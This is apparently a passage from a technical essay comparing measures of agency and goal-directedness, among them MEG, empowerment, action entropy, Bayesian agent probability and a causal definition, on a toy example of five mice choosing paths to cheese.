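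Their other two conditions, effect and asymmetry, don't make the rational mouse an agent either. If the outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the effect of the action in bits equals the value in the entropy column for each mouse. The asymmetry is −1 bit for every mouse except the one that always goes left, for which it is 0. The 80% mouse and the coin-tosser therefore meet all three conditions, and the other three mice don't. If the observer instead records the outcome as both the side the cheese is on and the mouse's final position, the state and action can be worked out exactly from the outcome, and vice versa. The asymmetry is then 0 for all five mice, so none of them is an agent.

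Making empowerment depend on what a system actually does causes a similar problem. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about describing the agency of AI systems, distinguishes potential from actual empowerment with an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has a lot of potential control over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one option, so the player's actual empowerment is smaller. In the cheese world, actual empowerment would be the information that a mouse's real choices carry about whether it gets the cheese, given the side the cheese is on. This again gives the values in the entropy column, so the coin-tosser scores highest and the rational mouse scores 0. *Active Inference* describes actual empowerment as too narrow for its general hypothesis but still useful for describing particular agents.

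Ye's "agency gain", the reduction in prediction error from knowing the system's action, is also higher for random behaviour here. Getting the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as 0. An ideal predictor that knows the mouse's policy and where the cheese is, but not the mouse's action, has an average squared error of 0.16 for the 80% mouse, 0.25 for the coin-tosser and 0 for the others. Knowing the action removes all the error, so these numbers are also the agency gains. The rational mouse's gain is 0 because the predictor already knows what it will do.

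### The mouse that always misses

The mouse that always goes away from the cheese does as badly as possible, but it gets the same score as the rational mouse on both measures of goal pursuit, because neither measure distinguishes reliable failure from reliable success.

Both measures are easy to fix if the observer is sure that the goal is to get the cheese. The signed version of MEG suggested in the MEG paper would give the mouse that always misses a score of −0.69. If the Bayesian calculation allows only error rates up to one half, the probability of "agent" rises to 0.87 for the rational mouse and falls to 0.003 for the other.

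The capability-based score of Everitt and colleagues can already be positive or negative. If every mouse can find the cheese each time, the score equals expected utility in this example, because random play earns 0 and the best possible play earns 1. The mouse that always misses scores −1, which they call "anti-goal-directedness".

### Why the coin-tosser looks like an agent

The coin-tosser's 0.56 probability of being an agent is perhaps the strangest number in the table, and the result gets worse with more evidence. After 100 rounds with exactly half the choices correct on each side, the probability rises to 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the 80% mouse and 0.96 for the rational mouse.

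This happens because the agent hypothesis has one unknown number, the error rate, while the device hypothesis has two, one for each side. Describing a coin-tosser as an agent that makes mistakes half the time is simpler than describing it as a device with two separate rates. Limiting the error rate to at most one half doesn't change the coin-tosser's score.

A third hypothesis, that the mouse chooses at random, fits the coin-tosser better. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the coin-tosser's ten rounds give probabilities of 0.60 for "random", 0.22 for "agent" and 0.17 for "device". Orseau and colleagues' method gave a randomly moving machine in their gridworld only an 8% probability of being an agent, so the 0.56 is partly a result of the simplification.

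The calculation also supports an objection by Kenton and colleagues, who argue that a choice between two actions is too simple for a goal to shorten its description. The rational mouse is ahead of the device only because it needs one error rate instead of two. Its odds of being an agent rise only from about 3 to 1 after ten rounds to about 26 to 1 after 100. In the gridworld, which had four directions and many squares, one straight run to a balloon produced odds of about 940 to 1.

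### Why the causal definition gives no verdict

The table does not show whether any of the mice is an agent under the causal definition, because each row describes a policy in one unchanged world. Whether a mouse qualifies depends on how its policy would change if its choices had different effects.

In the icy world that Kenton and colleagues use, the mouse can't see the cheese, so putting it mostly on the left changes which direction is best. Here the mouse sees the cheese before choosing, so the best rule is to go wherever the cheese is, even if the left side becomes more likely. This fits their theory. Under its assumptions, an agent's rule responds to a change in another variable's mechanism exactly when that mechanism is "strategically relevant", meaning that it can affect which rule is best.

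A more useful experiment is to cross the paths, so that going left takes the mouse to the right and vice versa. Suppose two mice have identical rows in the table and both always went to the cheese before the change. One learns to head away from where it sees the cheese, so it still gets the cheese every time and counts as an agent. The other keeps its old rule, so its expected utility falls from 1 to −1 and it doesn't count as an agent.

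The same experiment could change our view of the other mice. If the mouse that always goes left switches to going right, it is probably trying to reach the left-hand square, although the measures in the table do not detect this. The mouse that always misses the cheese might have learned its rule when the paths were crossed and been unable to learn since. In that case, its training would count as an agent that sought cheese, but the mouse itself would not.

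### Access, scale and choices

The measures also differ in what an observer needs, what kind of answer they give, and how much the observer must decide beforehand.

| Measure | What the observer needs | Kind of answer | What the observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The policy and its effects in the environment | A degree | The performance measure |
| MEG | A record of the system's behaviour and the ability to run other policies in the environment | A degree | The utility function or target variables, and which variables are decisions |
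| Empowerment | The effects of each available action, but not the policy | A degree | The outcome, the number of steps, and what the system knows when it acts |
| Entropy of the action given the observation | A record of observations and actions | A degree, but Hafez and colleagues only ask whether it is above zero | Which variables count as observations and actions |
| Probability of "agent" | A record of behaviour and a model of the environment | The probability of a yes-or-no claim | The goals, the devices, their weights and the likely error rates |
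| Causal definition | The ability to change the environment and let the system adapt | Yes or no | The variables, and which of them count as mechanisms |

Small samples are a problem even with access to a record. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows an observer to replace the policy with a set of recorded runs, and calls the result an unbiased estimate of MEG. That can't be quite right for the coin-tosser, because its true score is 0 and the estimate is above 0 unless exactly half the choices are correct. Over ten rounds, a coin-tosser would average about 0.05 nats, and roughly one in nine would score at least 0.19, as much as the 80% mouse. The error shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

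The last column of the table matters more because small changes in the observer's choices can reverse a result. Suppose the agent hypothesis includes a second goal, being on the left, with the same weight as reaching the cheese. The probability of "agent" rises from 0.01 to 0.62 for the mouse that always goes left. It falls from 0.77 to 0.62 for the rational mouse, since half the weight now goes to a goal that doesn't explain its behaviour.

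The choice of devices matters just as much. If half the weight of the device mixture goes to a ready-made rule that never makes mistakes, "go to the side where the cheese is", the rational mouse's probability of being an agent falls to 0.15. Whether the rule should get that much weight depends on how simple it seems to the observer.

Empowerment is less flexible, but it depends on when the mouse has to choose. The original definition uses a sequence of actions fixed in advance. A mouse that has to choose a direction before it sees the cheese gets it half the time whichever way it goes, so its empowerment over getting the cheese is 0, although it still has 1 bit of empowerment over its position. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far, because the person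 it models can see the state of the world while acting. Tsiokos notes that empowerment depends on which outcomes the modeller distinguishes, and concludes that statements about agency are always relative to a description.

### How each measure relates to rationality

Expected utility is the only measure in the comparison that coincides with textbook rationality, because a rational policy is defined as one that maximises expected utility. The other measures are more weakly related to textbook rationality.

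A rational policy can get a high MEG score or a score of 0, depending on how many other actions are equally good. A top score shows only that the policy is either the best or the worst. With the sign added, a top positive score implies perfect rationality in a Markov decision process, since only a best policy can reach it. A middling score doesn't show whether a policy is rational, because it can result from mistakes, as it does for the 80% mouse, or from ties between equally good actions.

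Empowerment and rationality are independent. All five mice have 1 bit of empowerment, but only one is rational. A mouse in a tunnel with a single exit has no empowerment, but it is rational because it has no alternative.

The entropy of the action has nearly the opposite relation to rationality that a measure of agency should have. Where there is always one best action, a rational policy must score 0, so a policy that scores above 0 is not rational. A rational policy can be random only when two or more actions tie for best. A score of 0 does not show that a policy is rational, since the mouse that always misses also scores 0.

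A high probability of "agent" doesn't imply rationality either. Even the 80% mouse would get a probability close to 1 if the observer watched it long enough. Rationality makes a high probability likely only if the agent hypothesis includes the right goal and no simple device, such as the ready-made rule, predicts the behaviour equally well.

The causal definition is harder to compare because it depends on what a system would do in many worlds. The mouse with the fixed rule is rational in one of them, but that isn't enough to make it an agent. A system that would choose the best policy in every altered world does count as an agent, provided the other assumptions of Kenton and colleagues hold, including that its decisions affect its utility. But an agent needn't be rational, since a mouse that adapts imperfectly, or adapts in order to keep missing the cheese, also counts.

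### Published comparisons

No published study seems to have applied all these measures to the same set of policies. The closest is an appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which compares MEG with the causal definition in the cheese world. Besides the objection about which variables count as mechanisms, a choice that doesn't affect MEG, the appendix describes a difference in how the two methods treat utility. The causal algorithm labels an existing variable, whether the mouse gets the cheese, as the utility. MEG adds a utility variable that depends on the existing one, because it treats utility as a mental state that the observer attributes to the mouse.

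The appendix also describes MEG as easier to calculate, but acknowledges one main drawback, that the score may not hold when conditions change. It suggests calculating MEG in altered environments as a possible remedy, but leaves this to later work. With the paths crossed, the mouse that adapts would still score 0.69. The mouse that keeps its old rule would also score 0.69, because it would now miss the cheese every time. Only the signed score would distinguish them, giving 0.69 for the first mouse and −0.69 for the second.

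Albantakis compared a different group of measures on simulated machines that had all learned the same task, and found that the measures often disagreed. Lassiter and Bent collected criteria for AI agents in 2026 but did not apply them to a common example. One of the protocols they describe, FIT-Eval, grades a system's purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The lowest grade for purpose is for purely reactive systems, which have no representation of a goal. The rational mouse might get that grade or a higher one, because we can't tell from its policy whether it represents the cheese as a goal or only reacts to seeing it.
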